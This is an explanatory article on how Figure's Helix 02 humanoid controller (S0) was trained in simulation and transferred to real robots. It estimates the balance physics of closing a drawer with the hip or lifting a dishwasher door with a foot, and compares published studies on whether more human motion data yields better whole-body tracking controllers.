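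The calculation shows how much practice is available but not how quickly S0 learned. Figure has not published the simulator's speed or the length of the training run. Simulating 200,000 robots lets each update to the network draw on a much wider range of movements and mishaps, but it doesn't make learning 200,000 times faster, because the updates have to happen one after another.

### Moving the policy to a real robot

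A policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot because it has learned forces that suit a particular body. In an extreme example from DeepMimic, Peng and colleagues took policies trained on their 45 kg character and ran them on a simulated Atlas, a 170 kg humanoid robot. The running policy scored 0.01, while a new policy trained on the same recording with Atlas's body scored 0.85.

A real robot behaves much like its simulated copy, but the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a motor may respond a little late. Toyota's robot did not walk stably at first, and the team had to refine its behaviour on the hardware.

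Domain randomization prepares the policy for these differences by varying the simulated conditions during training. One simulated robot might be heavier than the design and stand on a slippery floor, while the next has weak motors and is pushed. A policy that relies on one exact value will fail in many of these simulations, so training favours movements that work across the whole range. If the real robot falls within that range, the policy should work on it without having trained on it.

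*HuMiT* randomises friction, bounciness, motor strength, the mass of each body part and the robot's starting position, and adds external pushes. It varies the mass of the hands more than the rest, which imitates carrying small objects. A robot that carries dishes would benefit from varying hand mass in this way. Figure calls S0's domain randomisation extensive but doesn't name the properties it varied.

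Researchers disagree about how much randomization motion tracking needs. BeyondMimic, an earlier tracker, kept it to a minimum. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) follows BeyondMimic's set-up but reports that randomizing more properties made the real robot's behaviour steadier. It demonstrates this on a Unitree G1 that dances, lifts a box and pushes.

Figure says S0's training allows it to transfer directly to real robots and work across the fleet. In 2025, the company had already run one walking policy on ten Figure 02 robots without adjusting it for any of them. That makes the claim plausible, though ordinary walking covers far fewer situations than whole-body movement in a kitchen.

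### From the walking controller to S0

Figure's first robot, Figure 01, walked in 2023 using a more traditional approach. *Figure 01 humanoid takes first public steps* (Oitzman, 2023) describes a controller that took a commanded speed and worked out how to balance and where to put the feet. The torso and pelvis moved as the controller regulated the body's angular momentum, and a separate team worked on using the arms and hands. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) describes the wider change in robotics from hand-engineered algorithms based on simplified physics to neural networks that control the whole body.

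The 2025 walking controller already used reinforcement learning and human reference movements. Figure explained that without those references, a policy might learn to walk in a way that works but lacks the features of a human gait. The company rewarded the policy for imitating human walking, including landing on the heel, pushing off with the toes and swinging the arms in time with the legs. Other rewards covered speed, power use and resistance to pushes and rough ground. Popular Science's *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet* presented the new stride as a way to address the robot's earlier "stiff shuffle-step".

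S0 extended this approach from walking to the rest of the body:

| | 2025 walking controller | S0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | Walking, amount not disclosed | Over 1,000 hours of varied movement |
| Reward | Imitation, speed, power use and robustness | Motion tracking, details not disclosed |
| What it follows | A walking speed | Target positions for all the joints |
| Simulated robots in parallel | Thousands | More than 200,000 |
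| What runs about 1,000 times a second | A torque controller that corrects the policy's output | The network itself |

The third row matters most for the kitchen because S0 accepts targets for the whole body, so the same network can take a step or lift a foot.

Figure says S0 replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ but doesn't explain what that code did. Since Figure had announced a learned walking controller the year before, the total may include an older walking system, code for balancing while using the arms, or code for switching between modes. It probably wasn't one program that did everything S0 does now.

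S0 also did not remove all hand-written control. In a later update, Figure wrote that stairs, ramps and uneven ground had until then required "hand-tuned mode switches and operator intervention", because S0 had no information about its surroundings. The updated S0 receives a 3D representation of the scene, which another model builds from the head cameras. It learned to climb stairs on thousands of randomised terrains. The robot in the January video only crossed flat floor, so it probably did not need those switches.

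### What Figure has not published

Figure has not published S0's reward or learning algorithm. It also has not reported how closely the robot follows a movement, how often the robot falls, or how S0 compares with the old code.

Knowing S0's reward would show how much of the humanlike movement came from the recordings, because penalties for high power use or sudden changes, which engineers often add by hand, can also make a robot move smoothly. It would also show which parts of the body had to be in the right place. The DeepMimic reward scores the positions of the hands, feet and centre of mass but does not score the pelvis position separately. *HuMiT* does. If S0's reward did too, that would help explain how the robot could place its hip accurately.

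The learning algorithm probably matters least. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* found that two other algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, could match or beat PPO at tracking human motion. Knowing which algorithm Figure used would mainly help others reproduce the training and estimate its cost.

Tracking error would be much more useful. Typical position errors in Araújo and colleagues' retargeting experiment were about 7 to 11 cm. An error of that size may not matter in a dance, but it could make a foot miss the edge of a dishwasher door. One average for all 1,000 hours would not be enough, because low errors on easy movements could hide failures on rare ones. In DeepMimic, a backward hop scored 0.73 as a backflip, so a good score doesn't guarantee the robot made the intended movement. Separate errors for the hip and feet would be more informative.

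S0's fall rate would show whether it can work for long periods, because even a small risk of failure adds up over time. *MimicAll* (2026), which trains one tracker for many humanoid bodies, reports that the tracker followed movements for 30 seconds without failure in 98.3% of attempts on bodies like those in its training, and in 93.5% on new variants of those bodies. If the risk stayed the same every half minute, the chance of getting through four minutes would be 87% and 58%, respectively. These figures come from different robots and movements, so they don't predict S0's performance.

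A single successful video can't reveal that risk. The Decoder's report on the dishwasher video noted that Figure had given no error rates. In August 2026, after the robot climbed a ladder with the updated S0, TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed success rates or testing conditions.

Comparing S0 with the old controller would show whether S0 made the robot better or mainly made its software easier to extend. Figure could run both on the same robot, with the same pushes and loads, and count the falls. The number of deleted lines measures how much code its engineers no longer have to maintain, but the old code may still have been steadier at some of the tasks it was written for.

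## How does the robot push with its hip or lift with its foot?

To close a drawer with its hip, a robot has to recognize that the drawer needs closing, find a pose that puts its hip against the front, and stay upright as the drawer resists. In Helix 02, S2 mainly handles the first task, S1 the second, and S0 the third. Figure has published what each layer receives and produces, but not the signals that passed between them during the hip push or the foot lift, so any step-by-step account is partly inferred from the design.

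### From an instruction to the motors

When someone tells the robot to carry bowls to the counter, S2 produces a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents the goal. Figure trained S2 and S1 of the first Helix together, so the vector came to contain whatever helped S1 produce the right movement, without anyone assigning a meaning to each number. According to Figure, S2 doesn't need to plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs.

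S1 combines the latest vector with what the robot sees and feels. It calculates targets for the arms and legs together, so it can account for the bowls when it places a foot.

S0 sends the motors five commands for each target from S1. Unless the software blends one target into the next, the target stays the same for all five commands, and only the measurements of the robot's joints and base (normally the pelvis) change.

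| Layer | Updates per second | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 7–9 in the first Helix, not disclosed for Helix 02 | Scene and instruction | Goal vector |
| S1 | 200 | Goal vector, cameras, fingertip touch, joint and body state | Target for every joint |
| S0 | 1,000 | Joint targets, joint state, base motion | Motor commands |

In the first Helix, S1 read S2's most recent vector from shared memory instead of waiting for a new one. The Decoder gives Figure 03's speed as 1.2 metres per second. At that speed, the robot would travel about 15 cm between S2 updates, if S2 still runs at its old rate, but only 6 mm between S1 targets and about 1 mm between S0 commands. So S2 is far too slow to correct a stumble.

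S0 received no images, so Figure later described this version as "blind to the world in front of it". S1 therefore had to convert camera images into joint targets that would bring the hip or foot to the right place.

This arrangement is not unique to Figure. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, describe the same three layers as a common approach to humanoid autonomy. *HWAM* (2026) also has an upper network that outputs reference movements and a lower one that adapts them using the robot's sense of its own body. Ze, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST2*, give the equations for a two-layer version:

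$$p_{\text{cmd}} = \pi_{\text{high}}(o, s)$$

$$q_{\text{target}} = \pi_{\text{low}}(s, p_{\text{cmd}})$$

Here $o$ is the camera image, $s$ is the state of the robot's body, $p_{\text{cmd}}$ is the movement command and $q_{\text{target}}$ is the set of joint angles sent to the motors' own controllers. The image appears only in the first equation.

The command in *TWIST2* contains the pelvis's speed, height, tilt and turning rate as well as the joint positions. Joint positions alone don't show whether the robot is upright, because it could hold every joint at the right angle while falling over. Figure mentions only joint targets, but S0 also receives the motion of the base, which would show that the robot was falling.

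### Moving a leg on purpose

Unlike the first Helix, Helix 02 has an S1 with outputs for the legs, so it can produce a pose with a raised foot. According to *HITCH* (2026), the advantage of a whole-body tracker is that controlling a robot's body comes down to producing a reference movement that the robot can physically make.

Ze and colleagues chose joint targets for the legs partly so the robot could manipulate objects with its legs. They trained a network on 50 demonstrations of a Unitree G1 kicking a T-shaped box towards a target on the floor. In every demonstration the robot kicked with its left foot and then stepped forward with its right to keep its balance. The trained network got the box to the target in 6 of 7 trials, although it could only kick forwards and couldn't walk around the box for a better angle. The tracker that carried out the kicks received no images, so a layer like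 S0 can carry out a kick if another layer aims it.

A robot still needs a way to choose which part of its body to use. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) makes this choice explicitly for a four-legged robot with an arm. Written constraints assign the arm to the upper drawers of a tool chest and a leg to the lower ones. A separate step selects the contact points, and the controller then moves the limbs to them.

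The closest published parallel to Figure's drawer leaves the choice to the controller. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PanTact*, put pressure-sensing patches on people's forearms and knees and recorded where and when they touched things. A network learned to predict the points where contact should happen. The controller then measures how close any part of the robot is to such a point:

$$d(p, q) = -T \log \sum_b \exp\left(-\frac{d_b(p, q)}{T}\right)$$

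The target point is $p$, the robot's pose is $q$, and $d_b$ is the distance from the point to the surface of body part $b$. With $T$ set to 2 cm, $d$ depends mostly on the nearest part. If the knee is 3 cm from the point and the foot is 10 cm away, $d$ is 2.9 cm, and the easiest way to reduce it is to move the knee.

In one task, a G1 swept objects off a counter into a bin and then pushed a cabinet closed. The people had closed it with the left knee, but the robot used either knee or a foot. It averaged 91% over 16 runs on a score that gives partial credit. Xu and colleagues did not test a hip.

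Helix 02 seems to work differently. S1 outputs a target for every joint, so the choice between hand and hip must already be built into those targets when they reach S0. S2's vector may bias the choice toward the hip, but Figure leaves the coordination of arms and legs to S1, so the choice more likely happens there.

### What a push does to balance

A standing robot's weight acts through its centre of mass, the average position of its mass. The floor pushes up on the soles of the feet, and the centre of pressure is the average position of that push. The centre of pressure has to stay within the support area, which is the space inside an outline drawn around the parts of the feet touching the floor. If it reaches the edge, the foot starts to tip.

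When the robot stands still and touches nothing else, the centre of pressure is directly below the centre of mass. A drawer that pushes back on the hip changes this. For a robot that stays still while pushing, the turning effects balance when

$$p = x - \frac{F h}{m g}$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position of the centre of mass and $p$ that of the centre of pressure, both measured towards the drawer. The drawer pushes back with force $F$ at height $h$, $m$ is the robot's mass and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The harder or higher the push, the further the centre of pressure moves away from the drawer.

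The robot can let $p$ move if its feet extend far enough to keep $p$ within the support area. It can also lean towards the drawer, which increases $x$ and returns $p$ to its original position, or step to create a new support area. *PanTact* combines leaning and stepping. Its whole-body planner keeps the feet planted and adjusts the posture when the target is within reach, and commands a step when it isn't. The robot in *HomeBody* opens a drawer by hooking the handle and walking backwards, so most of the drawer's travel comes from the robot's steps.

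If the centre of pressure can't move far enough, the robot accelerates away from it. With no outside force, and the centre of mass staying at a height $h_c$, the acceleration is

$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{h_c}(x - p)$$

Once a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor is toppling, the distance between $x$ and $p$ roughly doubles every 0.2 seconds. In that time, S0 sends about 200 commands, S1 sends about 40 targets, and S2 would update once or twice at its old rate.

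Older balance controllers could handle contact on parts of the body other than the hands and feet, but according to Murooka and colleagues, the controllers had to be given the contact points in advance. Figure lists no such input for S0, so S0 would have to respond to how the contact affects the body.

### Closing the drawer with the hip

Figure states that the robot closed the drawer with its hip because its hands were full. The rest of this sequence follows from the design:

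1. S2's goal vector reflects the current stage of the task, such as putting dishes away.
2. S1 locates the drawer, probably with the head cameras, since the palm cameras would mostly show whatever the robot was holding.
3. S1 outputs a series of whole-body poses that bring the pelvis towards the drawer front while the arms keep hold of the dishes.
4. The hip touches the drawer and stops short of its target. S0 keeps driving the joints towards the target, which creates the push.
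5. The drawer slides shut, and S1 changes its targets to bring the robot upright again.

Xu and colleagues create the push in step 4 deliberately. They place the target inside the object, at a depth equal to the desired force divided by a chosen stiffness. If the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, a 30-newton push needs a target 3 cm behind the drawer front. S1 could have learned to output such targets without anyone programming the rule.

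Figure 03 probably can't directly measure contact at its hips or feet. Figure describes touch sensors in its fingertips that detect a force of three grams, but mentions none on the hips or feet. The joints provide a rougher signal, because they lag behind their targets when something blocks the body. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) notes that joint readings can serve as a coarse sense of touch for the whole body. The robot might be able to tell from them that something is resisting its pelvis, but not exactly where it touches.

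Figure has not published any forces, so the size of the balance problem has to be estimated. The Decoder gives Figure 03's mass as 60 kg. Suppose the drawer resists with 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3 kg object, and touches the robot 0.9 m above the floor. The centre of pressure then moves

$$\frac{30 \times 0.9}{60 \times 9.81} = 0.046 \text{ m}$$

or 4.6 cm away from the drawer. Suppose also that each foot is 25 cm long and 10 cm wide, and that the centres of the feet are 20 cm apart. The support area is then 30 cm across, with 15 cm from the middle to either side. If the robot stood on one foot, it would have only 5 cm.

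| Force from the drawer | Shift in centre of pressure | Room left on two feet | Room left on one foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 N | 2.3 cm | 12.7 cm | 2.7 cm |
| 30 N | 4.6 cm | 10.4 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 60 N | 9.2 cm | 5.8 cm | None, the foot tips |

With both feet down, the robot should therefore be able to push an ordinary drawer easily. If it bumped the drawer in the middle of a step, it would have almost no balance margin at 30 newtons unless it leaned. Leaning 4.6 cm towards the drawer, or about 3° from the ankles, would cancel the shift. The floor must also provide 30 newtons of sideways friction, but that is only 5% of the robot's weight, and a dry kitchen floor can provide much more.

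The distance the hip has to travel may be a bigger problem than the force it has to apply. The pelvis is close to the centre of mass, so moving the hips tends to move the centre of mass too. If the robot keeps its feet planted and follows a drawer with its hips for 30 cm, its centre of mass will be well outside the support area. The robot can reach a few centimetres further by tilting its upper body the other way, as people do, but closing a wide-open drawer probably requires a step.

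The drawer can also suddenly stop resisting, for example when a soft-closing mechanism pulls it in. A robot leaning 4.6 cm into it then has nothing to lean on. To bring the body back, its centre of pressure has to move more than 4.6 cm towards the drawer, which is easy on two feet but barely possible on one. S0 would detect the change only once the body began to move.

In *PanTact*, the robot sometimes left the cabinet partly open because the controller prioritized balance over reaching the contact point. S0 could face the same conflict, since it has to both follow S1's pose and stay upright. Xu and colleagues also found in simulation that a tracker given only hand and contact targets got closer to the contact points than one that had to follow every joint, though it was less accurate with the hands. Figure's design resembles the tracker that follows every joint, which may make it harder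 to place a hip precisely.

### Lifting the door with the foot

The layers divide the work the same way here, but the robot has to free a foot first. Figure has not described the movement in detail. S1's targets would have to shift the body over one leg, bring the other foot under the edge of the door and raise it. S0 would have to keep the robot balanced on one foot as it took the load. The weight shift may come partly from S1's targets and partly from S0's corrections, and a viewer can't tell the two apart on video.

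Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes a similar sequence in a later demonstration, where a robot shifts its weight onto one leg and presses the pedal of a rubbish bin with the other foot. In the same demonstration, a robot pushes an office chair under a desk, with much of the force coming from foot placement and posture.

For the dishwasher, assume a uniform 5 kg door lying level. The hinge carries half its weight, so holding up the free edge takes about 25 newtons. If the edge is 0.4 m from the centre of the standing foot, and the robot's centre of mass is directly above that foot, the centre of pressure moves

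$$\frac{25 \times 0.4}{60 \times 9.81 + 25} = 0.016 \text{ m}$$

or 1.6 cm towards the door. With the door in front of the robot, the assumed 25 cm foot has 12.5 cm of room in that direction. If the robot stands sideways to the door, it has 5 cm. Either would be enough. Pressing a pedal has the opposite effect, because the pedal pushes up on the foot: 30 newtons at the same distance would move the centre of pressure about 2 cm away from the pedal.

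The door is probably a smaller problem for balance than the robot's own leg. Before the foot can leave the floor, the centre of mass has to move about 10 cm sideways, from midway between the feet to above the standing one. If the raised leg weighs 10 kg and its centre moves 20 cm forwards, the robot's centre of mass moves 3.3 cm forwards, twice the effect of the door. Leaning the torso back by a similar amount would offset this. A robot that can hold its leg out in front of it has already solved most of the balance problem.

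The load also falls as the door rises. At 45°, the foot needs to push with about 17 newtons at right angles to the door, although part of that push is horizontal. Many dishwashers have springs that carry some of the door's weight, so a well-balanced door may need just a few newtons to keep moving. Lifting the door abruptly would take more force because the foot would have to accelerate it as well as support it.

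The foot must also stay under the edge. The free end of a hinged door moves along an arc, so a foot that rises straight up will slide along the door or lose contact. S1 can correct this from the cameras if they have a clear view past the dishes. S0 can't, because while the robot is balanced, S0's inputs don't show that the foot is in the wrong place until the load on the leg changes.

### What recordings of people can contribute

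Human recordings probably help most with the parts of these movements that don't depend on the drawer or the door. Every walking clip shows the person briefly standing on one foot, and clips of kicking or stepping over things show this for longer. Each time, the person shifts their weight over the standing leg before lifting the other foot. People also lean back when they hold a leg out in front, and tilt their upper body in the opposite direction when they swing their hips to one side.

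The recordings could also affect how the movements look. Several combinations of ankle, hip and torso angles would keep the centre of pressure inside the foot. A controller trained on human motion is likely to produce one that people use, if that combination is compatible with S1's targets.

If a clip of a hip push leaves out the drawer, the robot also has to balance differently from the person. Suppose the person leans 4.6 cm into the drawer. The drawer supports them, so their centre of pressure stays in the middle of their feet. A simulated robot copying the lean without a drawer has to move its centre of pressure 4.6 cm towards where the drawer would be to avoid falling. The poses match, but the turning effect at the feet differs by 27 newton-metres, so S0 would practise the lean but not the push.

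*Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) treats this missing force information as a general obstacle to stable contact. If Figure used random pushes during training, they could partly make up for the missing information, because a steady push on the pelvis has much the same effect whether it comes from a drawer or something else.

Researchers can also add contact information to recordings afterwards. Xu and colleagues note that standard motion-capture data doesn't directly provide contact goals a robot can achieve, so they replayed recorded movements on a simulated robot, marked points that its surface reached, and trained a controller to touch those points on command. This teaches a robot to put its knee in a particular place, but it doesn't provide information about the weight of a dishwasher door or the resistance of a drawer.

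## Does more human motion data make a better controller?

Figure has never published results for a version of S0 trained on less human motion, so its work doesn't show what the 1,000 hours contributed. Other groups have made such comparisons, mostly on the Unitree G1, which has 29 motorised joints. These comparisons are recent; *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) still called the effect of adding data to such controllers "underexplored".

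Results since then suggest that more recordings help, but that the benefit shrinks after a few hundred hours unless the new recordings show new kinds of movement. They also suggest that following recordings doesn't by itself teach a robot to use objects.

### SONIC: up to 611 hours

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, describe NVIDIA's whole-body controller for the G1. They started with about 700 hours of motion capture and removed clips that the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting down. That left 611 hours, or 110 million frames at 50 frames a second. They then tested the effect of three changes:

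| What they changed | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion | 4 million frames (22 hours) | Over 100 million frames (611 hours) |
| Network | 1.2 million parameters | 42 million parameters |
| Computing | 16 GPUs | 128 GPUs |

The main test used 7,016 simulated clips of movement types absent from training. A run failed if the height of the robot's pelvis, hands or feet strayed more than 25 cm from the recording. Success rose with each of the three changes. The smallest network succeeded on 98.0% of clips and the largest on 99.6%, a fivefold drop in failures. The typical position error fell only from 27.7 to 23.8 mm.

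Luo and colleagues drew the smaller training sets evenly from all the types of movement, so even the 22-hour set was quite varied. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of more examples of each type.

On a real G1, the largest network completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. The upper body was almost as accurate as in simulation, but the average foot error rose from 29 to 54 mm. Even a very good tracker may therefore need camera input to place a foot on an object.

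### Humanoid-GPT: up to 2 billion frames

The robotics company Galaxy General (Galbot) used far more data for AstraBrain-WBC 0.5. Machine Heart's *Beyond SONIC* reports that the company scaled the data from 200,000 to 2 billion frames, but the research paper, *Humanoid-GPT* (Qi, Chen et al., 2026), gives the starting point as 2 million.

The 2 billion frames include faster and slower copies that Qi and colleagues made of every clip, which multiplied the data by about five. At 50 frames a second, the full set would last about 11,000 hours and the original recordings about 2,200. The team sorted the clips into about 300 groups, trained separate expert policies on them with reinforcement learning, and then trained one network to reproduce the experts' actions.

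They tested the result in simulation on clips from AMASS that they had kept out of training:

| Frames | Network parameters | Success | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.7 million | 83.3% | 62.7 mm |
| 20 million | 5.7 million | 86.0% | 46.5 mm |
| 200 million | 22.1 million | 88.3% | 44.8 mm |
| 2 billion | 22.1 million | 90.4% | 41.5 mm |
| 2 billion | 80.4 million | 92.6% | 41.0 mm |

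The network also grew between 20 million and 200 million frames, so that step doesn't isolate the effect of more data. In the other two steps, the network stayed the same, and ten times more data cut failures by 16% and 18%. The position error fell by 26% between 2 million and 20 million frames, but by only 7% between 200 million and 2 billion. Figure's 1,000 hours would contain 180 million frames at the same frame rate, close to the 200 million after which more data improved precision only slightly.

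Qi and colleagues had a real G1 perform four dances that were absent from training. With the 22.1-million-parameter version, the robot's joints were on average 5° to 6° from their targets. GMT, an older controller that learned from about 6 million frames, was less than 1° worse on every dance. Joint error is only one measure of performance, but the advantage on hardware was small for such a large difference in data.

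### More hours or more kinds of movement?

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, ran the cleanest test of how training data affects the controller. They kept the network and the amount of simulated practice the same and trained their controller, ScaleBFM, on five sets of motion for the G1, each containing all of the previous one. The first three held one third, two thirds and all of the BONES-SEED collection, excluding clips reserved for testing. The fourth added six other collections and the fifth added one more, for a total of 102 million frames, or about 570 hours.

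Zeng and colleagues measured variety by grouping similar poses and movements into clusters and counting how many clusters each set covered. One third of BONES-SEED covered 93.7% of the clusters, the same share as the whole collection. The additional collections raised coverage to 98.3% and then to almost 100%.

Tripling the amount of BONES-SEED data barely improved the controller. Adding the other collections also did little for its performance on reserved BONES-SEED clips, but clearly improved its performance on 1,649 clips from other sources. The controller therefore improves mainly when the added data contains new types of movement, and mainly on movements like those. Zeng and colleagues point out that a controller trained only on clips of people walking forwards learns only that behaviour, however many clips there are.

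The recordings determine only what the policy attempts when it practices in simulation. Running more simulated robots for longer before each update improved results in nearly every test. Part of S0's quality may therefore come from Figure's 200,000 parallel simulations, regardless of what the recordings contained.

A controller may also use less of a collection than the collection's size suggests. For *HoloMotion-1.5*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,103 hours of motion for the G1, probably the largest collection in this group of studies. Their network has 406 million parameters but uses only 4.2 million at each step. They first trained a general controller on part of the collection, then added 6,827 hours reconstructed from internet video and trained 1,024 small specialist networks to correct the controller's actions.

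The specialists raised the number of completed test clips by 13 out of 2,500, so a short period of extra training brought little benefit. Because the simulated robots practised on only 448 hours of distinct motion during this stage, the result doesn't show what they would have learned from practising all 10,103 hours.

### A controller trained on 3.5 hours

In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained their controller, RGMT, on only about 3.5 hours of motion from LAFAN1 and AMASS. They removed repetitive clips, poor recordings and movements the robot couldn't make. RGMT trained on a single GPU and followed 98.3% of motion-capture clips in simulation, compared with 84.6% for GMT and 89.2% for another tracker, Any2Track. Both of those trained on roughly ten times as much motion or more. RGMT also ran on a real G1, following movements from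 recordings, video and live teleoperation.

The network's design explains much of this. RGMT receives a window of past and upcoming target poses and weights each one based on the robot's recent movement. When Ma and colleagues replaced the weighting component with one that ignored the robot's movement, the success rate fell 8.5 points to 89.8% with the same 3.5 hours of data. That drop is larger than Humanoid-GPT's gain when its data grew from 2 million to 2 billion frames, although the two teams used different tests.

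### Why the success rates disagree

RGMT's 98.3% and Humanoid-GPT's 92.6% can't be compared directly, because each team chose its own clips and its own definition of failure. Any2Track, for example, scored 89.2% in Ma and colleagues' test but 61.6% when Luo and colleagues tested it on unseen types of movement.

*HumanTracker* (2026) provides a shared test based on 153 hours of optical motion capture. It also includes HumanScore, a rating from 0 to 100 that a network learned from people's preferences between pairs of robot movements. Wang and colleagues compared published controllers on its 2,500 test clips, all in simulation:

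| Controller | Human motion | Success | HumanScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMT | About 33 hours | 46% | 6 |
| ScaleBFM (medium) | About 570 hours | 87% | 47 |
| SONIC | 611 hours | 89% | 50 |
| HoloMotion-1.5 | 10,103 hours | 90% | 39 |
| Humanoid-GPT | About 11,000 hours, including altered copies | 91% | 54 |

Success rises steeply between 33 and 570 hours of motion data, then hardly changes. The controllers differ in their networks and training, so the early rise can't be attributed to data alone. Humanoid-GPT also had an advantage because it received the simulated robot's exact position and heading, which a real robot would have to estimate. Galaxy General makes Humanoid-GPT and hosts the benchmark's code, so an independent comparison would be useful.

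HoloMotion-1.5 completed slightly more clips than SONIC but scored 11 points lower on HumanScore, despite a motion collection more than 16 times the size. More data evidently doesn't guarantee movement that people prefer to watch. For a robot praised for moving like a person, HumanScore may matter more than the success rate.

All the controllers struggled near the floor. On clips of crawling, rolling and other low movements, the best result was 33%.

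### Reusing recorded movements for new goals

A kitchen robot has to do more than repeat recorded movements, because its drawers and dishes won't be where they were in any recording. Two projects from 2025 tested ways to use human movement for goals set after training, but neither measured the effect of adding data.

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) first trained trackers on recordings lasting several minutes, using the same rewards and settings for every movement. They split each recording into one-second sections and started more attempts shortly before the points where the robot often failed. A real humanoid then performed jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. Agility on hardware therefore doesn't require 1,000 hours of motion data, at least for movements the robot has practised.

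Unfamiliar movements are harder to follow. Luo and colleagues retrained BeyondMimic on the 4.6 hours of LAFAN1 and tested it on unseen movement types from their own collection. It followed 82.0% of the clips, compared with 98.5% for SONIC in the same simulator. Since SONIC also had a different network and far more computing power, data may explain only part of the gap.

To reuse the movements, Liao and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the trackers' behaviour. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a short plan of body states and actions remains. At each step, a formula for the new goal adjusts the plan, for example by penalising distance from a destination or closeness to an obstacle. The real robot walked to chosen points, avoided obstacles and followed a joystick without retraining, while keeping the style of the original movements.

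BFM-Zero, from Carnegie Mellon and Meta, puts movements, poses and rewards in one shared space. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained a policy that receives a vector $z$, a list of numbers representing what to do. A second network, $B$, converts any body state $s$ into a vector in the same space. After training, a user can ask for three kinds of behaviour:

$$z_{\text{pose}} = B(s_{\text{goal}})$$

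$$z_{\text{reward}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

$$z_{\text{movement},\,t} = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+H} B(s_{t'})$$

The second formula averages $N$ states from the robot's simulated practice, weighting each by its reward $r$. If the reward is 1 when the right foot is high and 0 otherwise, only states with the right foot high contribute to the average, and the resulting vector directs the policy towards them. The third formula adds up the states in the next $H$ steps of a recording.

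LAFAN1 was the only human motion in BFM-Zero's training, and it served mainly as a guide to style because the policy never had to match a particular clip. Another network learned to distinguish recorded movement from the robot's, and the policy earned more reward when its movement resembled the recordings.

In simulation, BFM-Zero tracked clips from AMASS, which it had not trained on, about as accurately as those from LAFAN1, but its error in reaching single poses was 33% higher on AMASS. The flexibility may also make it less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, BFM-Zero completed 18 of the 40 LAFAN1 clips and SONIC completed 28, even though BFM-Zero had trained on that collection. *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* (Lindahl, 2025) describes a real G1 running a few steps after a push and regaining its balance, without specific training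 for that response.

### Does following people teach contact with objects?

SONIC offers the most direct evidence, because Luo and colleagues used a tracker already trained on 611 hours of motion to press a pedal with the robot's foot. The tracker received no camera images and could not find the pedal on its own, so the team connected it to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes images and language as input and outputs robot actions. They trained the VLA on 200 demonstrations of a robot walking to a rubbish bin and opening it with the pedal. It then succeeded in 7 of 10 trials.

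In a longer task, the robot had to pick up a drinks can, carry it to a bin, press the pedal and drop the can inside. After 1,000 demonstrations with various objects, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. The tracker provided balance and coordination, but the robot still needed examples of the task to learn when to lift its foot and where to put it.

The form of the command also mattered. The VLA normally sent the tracker a compact code that the tracker had learned for describing movements. When it sent explicit human body poses instead, success fell to 2 of 10 on the pedal task and to zero on the task with the can. Ten trials are too few for precise rates, but the drop on the can task is unlikely to be due to chance. Helix 02's S1 also sends explicit targets, but they are for the robot's own joints rather than a human body, so it may avoid some of this problem.

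Other systems that use the legs or the whole body also needed something beyond a library of human movement:

| System | Contact | Additional data or training |
|---|---|---|
| SONIC | Foot on a pedal | 200 robot demonstrations |
| OpenHLM | Foot on a pedal | 40 robot demonstrations |
| TWIST2 | Foot kicking a box | 50 robot demonstrations |
| PanTact | Knee or foot closing a cabinet | Contact recordings from people wearing pressure sensors, and simulated practice at touching marked points |
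| VisualMimic | Pushing a box, kicking a football | Simulated practice at each task, using vision |

*VisualMimic* (2025) shows that a robot can get the additional training without a person steering it. Its tracker learns from human motion, and a separate policy for each task turns camera images into targets for the tracker. *ContactMimic* (2026) makes contact part of the controller's goal. None of the systems in the table was tested on closing a drawer with a hip.

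A good tracking score can also miss how well a robot handles physical contact. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained variants of one G1 controller on the same motions, changing design choices such as whether random forces acted on the hands during training. Some choices clearly affected tracking, while others mainly affected how hard the motors worked or how well the robot could interact physically. Two controllers could therefore follow a recording equally well but differ when pushing something. HumanTracker's "interaction" clips don't test this either, since Wang and colleagues describe them as a test of coordinated gestures.

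Data cleaning can widen the gap. Luo and colleagues removed clips of sitting and climbing stairs, and Qi and colleagues removed clips that explicitly involved objects. Both had good reason, because the robot can't perform these movements without the objects. But the filters also discard many examples of people leaning on things or bracing against them. If Figure cleaned its 1,000 hours in the same way, S0 may have trained on very few such examples.

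Tairan He (2026), in *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills*, argues that scaling a single ingredient can't produce a generally capable humanoid. In He's view, human motion provides a starting point for whole-body movement, but vision and interaction need their own training. The results with pedals, boxes and cabinets fit this argument well.

### When a person is a poor model for a robot

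Some human movements suit a robot badly even after retargeting. A robot may lack the strength or range of motion to push itself up from the floor as a person does, and retargeting may leave errors in the recording. Ma and colleagues warn that a controller can amplify these faults, because one bad target puts the robot in a state from which the next target is harder to reach. Human recordings also have gaps, so Agility trained its controller on random hand positions.

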